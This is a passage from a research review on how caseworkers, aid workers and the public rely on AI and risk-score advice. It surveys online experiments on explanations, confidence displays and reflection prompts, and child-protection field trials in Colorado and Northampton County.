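Training might make officials more careful, and do so more reliably than a scandal. A comparison of military cadets with the public offers some evidence, though the task was unrelated to public services. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds. The experiment used the judge-advisor design, with advice from a supposed AI or a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

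In the easier trials with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets therefore seem to have over-relied less. Training is one possible reason, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they took the survey three years later.

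Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively. These figures are hard to interpret as under-reliance because they appear to include trials in which the person already agreed with the AI. Each of the 702 people did five easier trials, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which should produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice, close to the 1,592 used in the comparison. Someone who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The comparison gives some reason to hope that trained staff can resist wrong advice, but it gives little evidence about whether they accept correct advice.

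### When the decision affects someone else

People may be less willing to share decisions about whom to help with a machine than tasks such as identifying aircraft. One online experiment tested this with microlending, in which individuals lend small sums to entrepreneurs through a website. Researchers randomly assigned participants to a for-profit platform, where lenders earn interest, or a prosocial one, where they lend without interest to help someone in need. They kept the decision process otherwise as similar as they could. Participants on the prosocial platform were more averse to algorithms and more strongly preferred decision support that seemed human.

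The researchers attribute this to self-humanisation, the wish to see oneself, and be seen by others, as fully human. People express it through qualities they think machines lack, such as warmth and emotional depth. Helping a stranger lets them show these qualities in a way that earning interest does not. Lenders who want to help therefore care more about empathy and about making the choice themselves, and an algorithm seems to offer neither.

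If the same holds for aid agencies and welfare offices, they should expect more resistance to a tool than a bank would. It may not hold, because a caseworker, unlike a lender, is not free to choose the person whose story moves her most. She has to apply a policy to people she may not warm to, and she may welcome a score that makes refusing them less of a burden. The experiment also does not show that the prosocial lenders were wrong to resist the algorithm. Helping has no single measure of success comparable to repayment with interest, so a lender who prefers her own choice may want something different from what the algorithm was built to find.

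The researchers suggest making decision support seem more human, for example through a conversational agent. This might reduce aversion, but a caseworker can't tell from a friendly manner whether the advice is right, so she could also accept more wrong advice.

Over-reliance can also harm people other than the decision-maker, such as the applicant in a public office. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, tested this with an interactive experiment where payments depended on the decisions. They found that participants relied too much on AI advice, even when it conflicted with the contextual information they had and their own assessment. This frequently led to inefficient results for the participants and undesired effects on third parties.

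These participants followed the AI against their own assessment, which is closer to the strict definition of over-reliance than anything in the teacher studies. They did so even with their own money at stake, which is discouraging because a caseworker usually has less to lose from a wrong decision than the applicant does. But the effect may depend on details of the task. A later experiment used a simplified online version, with advice from ChatGPT in half of the trials and from another participant in the other half. People took both kinds of advice at similar rates, and a time limit made no significant difference. The time limit always came in the second half of the experiment, after participants had practised, which could have hidden its effect.

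### What the public prefers

Other surveys measure whether people want algorithms to allocate scarce resources at all. This is a question of legitimacy rather than reliance. For example, a school's staff may follow or ignore an algorithm's advice whether or not parents approve of the algorithm.

Whether the public prefers AI or human decision-makers depends heavily on what people have in mind when they compare them. In one set of experiments, laypeople valued impartiality in the allocation of scarce resources and thought AI more capable of it than humans, yet they still preferred human decision-makers. The preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to human bias. In surveys about limited healthcare resources, people associated human staff with agency and emotion, and computer programs with decisions free of bias and error. Here too, preferences could be shifted, and telling people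 that a program performed better than average was enough to make them prefer it.

A choice between a human and an algorithm also leaves out most of the ways institutions allocate resources. Johnson and Zhang, in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked parents about algorithms for allocating school resources and compared these with administrative rules, lotteries, petitions from families and professional judgment. This wider comparison is closer to the decision an office faces. An office that abandons a housing score, for example, may turn to careful human judgment of every file, but it may also go back to a waiting list or to favouring the applicants who complain most.

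People also judge a system by what it gives them. Pfeuffer reports an online experiment with 929 people and four allocation scenarios, which varied how much the system explained and whether the participant got a favourable result. A favourable result was the strongest predictor of whether people thought the system fair, trusted it and accepted it. An aid agency that surveys only the households on its cash list would therefore probably overestimate how acceptable its selection method is. Staff may get the opposite impression, because people who were refused are more likely to come back and argue. If so, caseworkers would hear far more about wrongly low scores than wrongly high ones, and might start to override low scores too often. None of these surveys tested this effect on staff, since they asked only the public.

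### A model of aid decisions without real participants

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) directly concerns humanitarian allocation but contains no evidence yet about how aid workers use advice. It describes a small statistical model designed to learn how people from many cultures think aid should be shared out. The data are meant to come from Allot, an online study in six languages that gives participants 27 core dilemmas in which the aid budget is too small to help everyone. The model would use their choices to estimate how much weight different groups of people give to seven ethical criteria. It would then use those weights to build a queue of households and aid packages for a person to review.

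Nowak has so far validated the model on simulated people. The simulation used a set of invented moral preferences to generate 5.6 million sessions with 104 million responses. Nowak then checked whether the model could recover these preferences without having seen them. It passed all 16 checks, although Nowak says that two were weaker than their titles suggest. The results show that the method can find preferences like those in the simulation, but not what real people prefer or whether their preferences have a structure that the model can represent.

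The study's website recorded 46 sessions from 12 people before its launch, and Nowak excluded them all as internal testing. Nowak also applied the scoring method to four real household surveys. The scores correlated fairly well with a standard measure of food consumption in three of them (0.70 to 0.80) and poorly in the fourth (0.29). Nowak points out that some agreement was guaranteed because food consumption is one of the inputs to the score.

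A later test should examine how reviewers rely on the system under the plan for human review. Under Nowak's rule, the system may build a queue but never reject anyone. With a fixed budget, however, the queue is in effect a recommendation about whom to help. Because it ranks packages by how much need they would meet per dollar, a household in severe need can appear below one that is cheaper to help. A reviewer who assumed that the neediest came first would approve the queue for the wrong reason, and the agency would see only that she had accepted it.

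### What a vignette leaves out

Participants in the teacher experiments had three short assessments and three scores to compare in one table, with the evidence against the lowest score right beside it. This setting can reveal the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, but it is unlikely to reveal the weak form, in which people never look for contrary evidence. Caseworkers may have to open a second system to find that evidence, and many wrong scores may get through because they don't. Even if few survey participants defer to the score, caseworkers could do so much more often.

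The participants also faced no consequences for departing from the score. They did not have to justify the decision in writing, get a supervisor to sign it or worry about blame if the teacher they kept turned out badly. In real decisions, blame for overriding the score would encourage an official to follow it, while blame for harming an applicant might encourage her to check it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) provides some evidence that such incentives matter. It argues that the usual rewards in AI-assisted work can themselves encourage over-reliance. In a test with 180 people, alternative reward schemes significantly reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of person and AI.

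Vignette experiments are better for detecting whether a detail affects decisions than for estimating how often officials make mistakes. If an applicant's name changes decisions even when people have time to think and expect someone to read their answers, it could well change them in a busy office too. A null result is harder to interpret, because people can hide a prejudice more easily in a survey than in a year of casework. Researchers could get closer to office conditions, without putting any applicant at risk, by giving civil servants thirty invented files to finish in an hour, putting the written assessment one click away, and requiring a short justification for every departure from the score.

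## Experiments on explanations, interfaces and workflow

When staff follow bad scores or ignore good ones, their office can change what the screen shows, the order in which they work, or their training. Researchers have tested such changes in controlled experiments, mostly online, with tasks such as diagnosing illnesses, planning meals and solving logic puzzles. Most participants were members of the public and some were doctors, but none were recruited as aid workers or welfare caseworkers.

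*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own.

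One experiment in the analysis used a tool that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identifying birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the tool. People looking for fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the tool, which was still below the tool's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. If this holds in public offices, teaching caseworkers more about housing may improve their judgment of when to rely on advice as much as redesigning the screen would.

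Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference across those experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated successor by the same team, covers only generative AI. It pooled 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set, and again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). This time, explanations and dividing the task between person and AI were each associated with larger gains over people alone. These comparisons between studies are exploratory, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers. The analysis also excludes the simple predictive models that many public offices use.

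### Explanations

An explanation should help a caseworker spot bad advice. If a line beside the man's 3 read "no eviction notice on record", she could see what the tool had missed, provided she read the line and thought about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely think through each explanation. Instead, they form a general impression of how competent the tool is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

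In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested explanations on graduates answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms, with 30 graduates or 20 doctors in each group. For each of 30 problems, participants made an initial decision alone, saw an AI tool's answer and confidence, made a final decision, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the tool from 0 to 10. The tool was right 71% of the time, and a second version that overstated its confidence was right 64% of the time.

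Some groups saw three- or four-sentence explanations that GPT-4o had written to support the tool's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Showing these every time made the doctors less accurate than showing no explanation. It also made graduates with the well-calibrated tool under-rely on it more when their trust was already low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stopped believing any of the explanations because they had seen so many convincing defences of wrong answers.

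### Language-model analysis as advice

Many scores come without a usable explanation, and an office might ask a chatbot for one. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations with 284 online participants. Some predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using a tool that was right 76% of the time, and others predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, using one that was right 62% of the time. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person might have led to the tool's prediction. One group saw these analyses one by one, another saw them all at once, and a third saw only the prediction.

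The analyses made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance in either task. This is perhaps unsurprising, because GPT-4 had no access to the tool's reasoning and had to guess at it. GPT-4 was also less accurate than the tool it was explaining, scoring 59% on income and 56% on reoffending. Its prompt stated that the study aimed to increase people's trust in AI advice.

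Li and colleagues then built an adaptive version that chose which analyses to show. It worked in three steps:

1. A model of human behaviour, trained on the first experiment, predicted how each analysis would change a participant's decision.
2. A second model predicted what the participant would have decided alone. The system combined this with the tool's recommendation to produce a target answer, which tends to be more accurate than either.
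3. The system showed whichever analysis was most likely to move the participant towards the target, and stopped when another would not help.

In a new experiment with 844 people, the adaptive version significantly reduced over-reliance in both tasks compared with every other way of giving the advice. It did not significantly reduce under-reliance compared with the other versions. In the income task, accuracy rose compared with the tool's prediction alone. In the reoffending task, accuracy rose significantly compared with unaided people and the other ways of presenting the analysis, but not compared with the prediction alone. Participants also needed fewer analyses, about three per case instead of five in the income task.

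The adaptive version works by presenting one-sided evidence. In the income task, when the target differed from the tool's prediction, only 11% of the analyses it chose supported the prediction. It often cited being male as evidence that someone had a high income, and being divorced as evidence that they did not. A welfare office could hardly let software steer caseworkers with facts like these, even if decisions became more accurate. Li and colleagues also warn that whoever sets the target could use the same method to turn officials against a particular group.

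### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure is simpler than an explanation. A caseworker should be able to use it to decide which advice to check, accepting a score marked 95% and spending her time on one marked 55%.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested this and five other designs with 108 people, 18 for each design. Participants answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone, then with the tool's answer, and finally with the answer and one of the designs. The tool was right in 1,674 of 2,160 answers (77.5%). Before any design was added, over-reliance and under-reliance were both common. When the tool was wrong, participants kept 109 of the 203 answers they had got right alone, a relative self-reliance of 54%. When it was right, they corrected 200 of the 481 answers they had got wrong alone, a relative AI reliance of 42%.

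The group that saw confidence levels became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004), but its trust in the tool did not change significantly. Chen and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, meaning that people matched their reliance more closely to the tool's reliability. That is plausible, but the accuracy gain could have come from less over-reliance, less under-reliance or both. The display also showed an estimate of the participant's own performance, which may have helped as much as the tool's confidence. The group had only 18 people, so the result needs repeating.

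A confidence figure is itself advice and can be wrong. A housing tool could report high confidence that the man is safe because nothing in its data mentions his landlord. Confidence can also be hard to interpret when it isn't shown as a number. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three designs, one of which highlighted the uncertain parts of a language model's answer. The highlighting had the least effect on reliance of the three and worsened people's opinion of the advice.

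### Asking for a judgment first

If a caseworker sees a low need score, such as a 3, before she opens a file, she may read everything in it as evidence that the applicant will cope. Asking for her judgment before showing her the score should prevent this anchoring. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding on their own. The office also needs a record of the caseworker's initial judgment to measure how much she relies on the AI.

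Reliance on advice is easy to misread without a record of people's unaided judgments. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from other people, that was right half the time. People followed both sources about equally, and agreed with about 13 more of the 40 right hints than of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically. But earlier participants had classified these faces correctly a little over 70% of the time with no guidance, so people would have agreed with about 28 right hints and 12 wrong ones even if they had ignored the guidance. The published averages imply that they agreed with about 30 and 17, so by this rough calculation the guidance lowered their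 accuracy overall.

Asking people for a judgment before they see the AI's advice may encourage them to stick to their first answer. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study always decided first, and the tool was about as accurate as they were. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Under-reliance was therefore the more frequent error, but the study had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show that deciding first was the cause. A caseworker who has already written her reasons in the file might find it even harder to change her mind.

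### Forced reflection and its cost

Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, try to make people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues popularized them in research on AI advice with an experiment on 199 online participants. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. In one design they chose before seeing the AI's suggestion, in another they had to click to see it, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, the three designs taken together significantly reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

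People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On average, these designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. In a public office, the quality of a decision might then depend more on which caseworker an applicant got.

Later experiments focused more on what happens when the advice is right. Bo and colleagues asked 400 people to answer two difficult questions from a law school admission test and to count the contents of jars in two photographs. Everyone answered alone, received advice written by GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad. One group saw the advice unchanged, and the others saw one of three modified versions.

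| Version | What people saw | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclaimer | The answer with a warning to verify it | Better appropriate reliance, but only on the logic questions |
| Highlighting | The answer with its uncertain parts marked | Least effect on reliance |
| Implicit answer | Guidance that left people to work out the answer | People relied on themselves better in both tasks, but took much longer |

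Overall, these designs reduced over-reliance, but they also reduced useful reliance, because people followed less advice of any kind. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they had chosen correctly, so asking staff how sure they feel would not reveal these mistakes.

This trade-off recurs because a general prompt to be careful doesn't show staff which advice is wrong. Suppose staff follow a tool in all 100 yes-or-no cases where they disagree with it. A new warning makes them keep their own answer in 20 of those cases, but they choose the 20 no better than chance. If the tool was right in 50 of the 100 disagreements, the warning prevents 10 errors and causes 10. If it was right in 90, the warning prevents 2 errors and causes 18.

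Bo and colleagues suggest deciding in each setting whether over-reliance or under-reliance matters more. A benefits office that flags claims for fraud might accept some under-reliance to avoid accusing honest people. A child-protection hotline may worry more about screeners dismissing a correct high score. Either organization can make this choice only if it measures both errors.

### Adjusting the help to the user's trust

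Srinivasan and Thomason tried to avoid the trade-off by varying the help with the person's trust in the tool. When trust was 4 or lower out of 10, the tool added an explanation supporting its answer. Under-reliance fell by 13 to 31%, depending on the task, and decisions became 10 to 19% more accurate. When trust was above 8, the tool added reasons its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance then fell by 10 to 23%, and accuracy improved by 8 to 20%. Using both kinds of help in the same session gave the best overall results.

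They also tried changing only the pace. When trust was high, a ten-second pause before the final decision reduced over-reliance. This supports Buçinca and colleagues' result and suggests that a pause is most useful when trust is high. When trust was low, a message that the AI was thinking did not reduce under-reliance, apparently because extra time does not give a doubtful person a reason to reconsider.

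The figures need some caution because they cover moments of high or low trust, and the help itself may have changed who reached those moments. The supporting explanations also came with a compulsory 15-second wait, which may account for some of the effect.

This method would be difficult to use in an office. Participants rated their trust after every problem, just after learning the right answer. Caseworkers seldom learn the right answer, and they would soon tire of rating a tool many times a day. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but could not do it accurately enough.

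### Feedback and errors that lean one way

Feedback should teach people how often the tool is wrong and on which cases. One group in Chen and colleagues' experiment saw a chart comparing the tool's past performance with their own. The evidence that this improved accuracy was weak (p = 0.092), and like the confidence result, it does not distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance. The chart's overall record helps someone decide how much to rely on the tool in general, but not which advice to reject. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants received feedback after every problem, and their trust still became high or low enough to harm their decisions.

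People also learn from patterns in the advice itself. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, dengue cases were over-represented in the training data of one version of the AI, a problem called class imbalance. The researchers tested how this interacted with base-rate neglect, the human tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. They told participants that colds were very common and dengue very rare in Europe. They selected the cases so that both versions of the AI were right exactly half the time, which left the pattern of errors as the main difference.

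Relative AI reliance averaged 0.55 with the balanced AI and 0.12 with the skewed AI, while relative self-reliance averaged 0.58 with the balanced AI and 0.75 with the skewed AI. Participants seem to have noticed that the skewed AI kept suggesting dengue and stopped following its advice, even when it was right. Some of this may have been reasonable, because they had been told that dengue was very rare, but the cases they saw with the skewed AI included many patients who had it.

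Seeing the skewed AI's advice still made them more likely to diagnose dengue, and over time they also did so more often before seeing the advice. With the balanced AI, they came to diagnose dengue less often. An office that notices staff ignoring a tool should therefore check whether the tool's errors are mostly in one direction before urging staff to trust it more. For example, a child-protection score built on records from heavily investigated neighbourhoods might overstate the risk for families there. Screeners could learn to dismiss its high scores and still come to think of those neighbourhoods as dangerous.

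### Training and reliance drills

Training should help staff recognise a tool's typical mistakes before they meet them in a real file, but the evidence for this is thin. In Skitka's experiment, which is the most direct test, a warning about common errors reduced only one of the students' two kinds of mistake. Li and colleagues gave every participant five practice cases with the right answers, so their results cannot show what practice adds. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompts during a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias in advance. On-screen reminders may therefore help an office more than an annual course.

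An office could use reliance drills to find out who needs training. Hunter and colleagues compare them to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to plant in the AI's advice. The mistake must be subtle enough that staff could miss it, but bad enough that they would have done better without the advice. The organisation then assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks whether it caused any harm and explains the drill to the staff involved. Someone who misses the mistake would get a warning the first time and a training course if it happened again. If many people miss it, Hunter and colleagues suggest changing the procedure or, in extreme cases, removing the tool.

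Unlike a scam email sent as a test, a planted score could make a real family lose its flat. Hunter and colleagues propose stopping a drill before it does serious damage and correcting any harm it causes. They advise minimising risk where decisions are urgent or irreversible, as they often are in aid and housing. Correction is also harder when help is scarce, because giving the flat to the right family means taking it from another. The applicants did not agree to take part and would have good reason to object. An office could avoid most of these problems by using closed or invented files, or by holding every decision until the drill is over.

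Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may also make staff anxious about being tricked or lead them to use unmonitored AI systems. Someone who had just failed a drill could pass the next one by rejecting all of the AI's advice. Mixing planted mistakes with correct advice that looks surprising would reveal this and let the office measure both over-reliance and under-reliance.

### From paid participants to caseworkers

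In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so online experiments may understate how much a tool can help professionals. The evidence is mixed, however. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, and Srinivasan and Thomason's results for doctors were broadly similar to those for graduates, although the doctors were also recruited online and their groups were small.

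The tasks differ from casework in more important ways. Participants usually saw a complete set of facts and had no private information, so the experiments probably undervalue a caseworker's reasons for disagreeing with a tool. The tools were also wrong between about a quarter and half of the time, so designs that encourage doubt will look better than they would in an office whose tool is usually right. Finally, participants spent minutes rather than months on a task. A prompt that makes people stop and think on the first day may be one they click through without thinking by the hundredth. Srinivasan and Thomason found that explanations worked less well when people saw them every time, which suggests that prompts could lose their effect quickly.

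Results that depend on a particular model will become outdated sooner. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote the advice or explanations in several of these experiments, and newer models may make fewer mistakes but give more convincing explanations for the ones they do make. The finding that people working with AI do not outperform the better of the two alone has lasted longer, since Vaccaro and colleagues found it with mostly older kinds of AI and again with generative AI.

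A newer language model would not necessarily make the score more accurate. Li and colleagues attribute their tools' limited accuracy mainly to the difficulty and uncertainty of the task, which a better-written explanation would not change. A model that could read the caseworker's notes might do more to improve it, because it could take account of the landlord's phone call, but only if she had written it down.

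## Field trials that gave caseworkers a risk score

In most of the online experiments, participants had the same information as the tool. In field trials, officials receive a score in addition to their usual sources of information, so these trials can show what happens when officials know things that are missing from the tool's data. The main evidence comes from two trials in American child protection and an older one in Swiss employment offices. None of the three involved aid workers.

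### How a screening team works

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial in a large Colorado county. Teachers, police officers, doctors and others call the county's hotline when they suspect child abuse or neglect. A hotline worker writes down the allegation, and on the next weekday morning a team of about five social workers, led by a supervisor, discusses it for about 20 minutes on average. One member looks up the family's records while another types notes into a shared document. The decision whether to send an investigator must be unanimous, and the team sends one for about 30% of reports. Some of the other families are offered voluntary help, but many never learn that anyone reported them.

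An investigation can be frightening and intrusive for a family that did nothing wrong, and a child in danger may suffer further harm if nobody visits. Grimon and Mills calculate from California records that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been reported earlier, without an investigation.

The tool scores each child from 1 to 20 on how likely the agency is to place the child in foster care within two years. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built it by fitting a fairly simple statistical formula to about 500,000 past records. If one child later went into foster care and another did not, the formula gives the first child the higher risk about 76% of the time. The chance of placement rises much faster near the top of the scale, from below 0.5% at a score of 1 to 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The screen showed these percentages,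 but the teams seem to have discussed only the scores.

Foster care placement is an imperfect sign of harm because it depends on the agency's own decisions. The designers still chose it because it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's data. An early tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also predicted whether someone would report the child again. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) reports that later versions dropped that prediction because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

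The Colorado score also leaves out the new allegation and relies mainly on the household's past contact with the agency. State law requires an investigation when the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has a low score because the household has no such history. If the new allegation would not count as abuse or neglect under state law, the team should not investigate, even if a long history gives the child a 19. Workers learned about such cases in training and knew what information the score used.

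### What happened to the children

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, and the analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. A computer randomly assigned each household to the intervention or control group when it first appeared in the trial, and the household stayed in that group if it was reported again. After hearing the allegation, the team could look up the children's scores for households in the intervention group, while the same screen showed no score for the control group. Grimon and Mills contrast this with an earlier trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which randomized families again with each report, so families with repeated reports became more likely to have had a score at some point. That trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was too disrupted by the pandemic and too weakly designed to detect effects on children.

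Teams did not have to use the tool. They recorded a score in 73% of cases where one was available, and they may have looked at it more often. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to count six kinds of visit that research has linked to maltreatment, such as visits for injuries and drug exposure. They combined these into an index of harm.

| Outcome | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
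| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per 1,000 children | 166 | −34 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Substance-related visits per 1,000 children | 79 | −34 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per 1,000 children | 12 | −2 (−16%) | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index, per 1,000 | 15 | −9 (−60%) | 0.004 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, although none of the six changes was significant at the 5% level. The 90% confidence interval for injury admissions runs from a fall of about 2% to one of about 39%. The current estimate of a 21% fall replaces the 29% that Grimon and Mills reported for the same number of children in an August 2025 version. The result for the most severely harmed children is the most striking, but Grimon and Mills had not registered that analysis in advance. They had registered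 the six outcomes but not their method of combining them. Other methods gave similar results.

The effects on inequality are much less certain. Without the tool, Hispanic children, girls and children in families receiving food assistance suffered more harm than other children. Black children also seemed to suffer more, but the estimate was imprecise. With the tool, the gaps appeared to shrink by 55 to 82%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, which Grimon and Mills have since attributed to a software error. Their new analysis suggests that the tool probably did not widen the gaps for Hispanic children, girls or children in families receiving food assistance, but it supports no firm conclusion about Black children, who made up only 170 of the 4,681 children.

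The same small number limits the evidence on racial gaps in investigations. In the main regression, among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other children. With the tool, the gap was about 2 points. But the reduction was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Grimon and Mills added hospital records to identify race, or when they used the statistical model they had registered in advance.

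### Better choices without more agreement

The overall investigation rate stayed the same when teams had the tool. With or without it, they investigated children with high scores at nearly the same rate as those with low scores, so any benefit to children did not come from investigating more high-scoring children.

The tool changed which children teams chose to investigate. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, the later harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the tool. Random assignment made the groups with and without the tool similar at the start, so this suggests that teams with the tool passed over fewer children in danger, although the difference was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6% when they did not.

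A simple measure of agreement would not have shown this. Suppose 100 families have a high score of 18, and 20 of them have a child in danger. Without the score, a team investigates 30 families and reaches 8 of those 20. With the score, it investigates a different 30 and reaches 14. The team investigates 30% of the high-scoring families both times, so an auditor using this measure would conclude that the tool had no effect, even though the team reached six more families with a child in danger. A manager who then pressed the team to follow high scores more often could undo the improvement.

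Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would not have solved the problem, because the teams did not record a decision before seeing the score, and a score of 18 is not an instruction to investigate. The tool can also be useful to people who don't follow it, if it helps them interpret other facts.

Grimon and Mills suggest that workers considered how much an investigation would help, as well as how great the risk was. About 30% of the children with the highest score had been investigated in the previous year, and another visit might have added little. An investigation might have done more for a child who scored 9 but whose mother's violent partner had just moved back in. The score summarised the family's history, which may have left the team more time to discuss what had changed.

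The teams' notes offer some support for this explanation. With the tool, the share of notes that mentioned custody or more than one child rose from 59% to 63% (p = 0.059). The share with words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from 65% to 69% (p = 0.039). Both increases are small, and many of the words about time refer to the family's history, which the score already covers. The notes therefore don't clearly show that workers paid more attention to facts the score left out.

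Stronger support comes from the types of cases in which children benefited. The tool reduced harm by about 0.1 standard deviations in the half of cases where the notes expressed uncertainty, and made no difference in the rest. The pattern was similar for cases with long discussions and for children with recent hospital visits. But Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by prompting the team to consider the family's history.

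In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. This may be sensible, because a middling score gives little reason to change a decision. Disregarding it also avoids a likely misunderstanding with a scale like Colorado's, where a 10 sounds like a medium risk but even a 15 means only a 14% chance of removal.

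### Whether the score would have done better alone

The trial shows that teams did better with the tool than without it. For complementarity, they must also do better than the tool alone. The law did not allow a third group of families in which the score decided, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened:

1. They ranked the children in the control group by score and assumed that the agency would investigate the top 30%.
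2. Where this rule and the team's decision agreed, they used the child's actual hospital record.
3. Where the team had investigated and the rule would not, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without an investigation.
4. Where the rule would have investigated and the team had not, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the child's recorded harm. They repeated this for a range of benefits.

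The teams with the tool did better than the score alone unless investigations had an implausibly large benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant. The third step favours the score, because some of those children would probably have suffered without an investigation, so a near tie is mildly encouraging for the teams. But the score alone was a weak comparison because it ignored the new allegation, and an automated system that used the allegation might have done better. Complementarity is plausible, but the trial does not establish it as firmly as Grimon and Mills suggest in their abstract.

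They also asked whether the county should have made investigations compulsory for the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, but only about 0.1 above average with it. A compulsory rule would therefore have had less room to reduce harm once teams could see the score. Leaving every decision to the score would also have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the teams made on their own.

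Grimon and Mills think that keeping the allegation out of the tool may have helped, because workers knew exactly what they had to add. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust advice. This evidence alone is not a good reason to withhold useful data from a tool, because the trial did not compare the score with one that included the allegation.

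### Supervisors who acted on the highest scores

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised trial with a different pattern. The trial covered 4,752 referrals (the agency's term for reports about children) in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual case records.

| | Colorado | Northampton County |
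| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Whether to investigate a new report | Which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Who used the score | A team that had to agree | Supervisors |
| Response to high scores | No increase in investigations | More foster-care placements and services at the highest risk |
| Main evidence of benefit | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |

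Little changed for lower-risk children in Northampton County, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. A measure of agreement with the score would have detected the response in Northampton County but not the one in Colorado. The stage of the decision may explain part of the difference. A screening team has a new allegation to discuss, and the law may determine the decision regardless of the score. A supervisor who decides which cases need closer scrutiny may have more freedom to act on a high score.

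The fall in later reports is encouraging but harder to interpret than a fall in hospital visits. Children in foster care no longer live with the parents who were reported, so there may be fewer reports about them whether or not removal was the best choice. Services could increase reports by bringing families into contact with more professionals who must report their suspicions. Fewer reports alone also don't show that the additional placements were justified, because removal is a severe step.

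The number of later reports in Colorado fell by about 5%. Reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from education professionals rose by 7.6%. None of these changes was statistically significant, so Grimon and Mills would have found no clear benefit if they had looked only at later reports.

### Advice that jobseekers' caseworkers ignored

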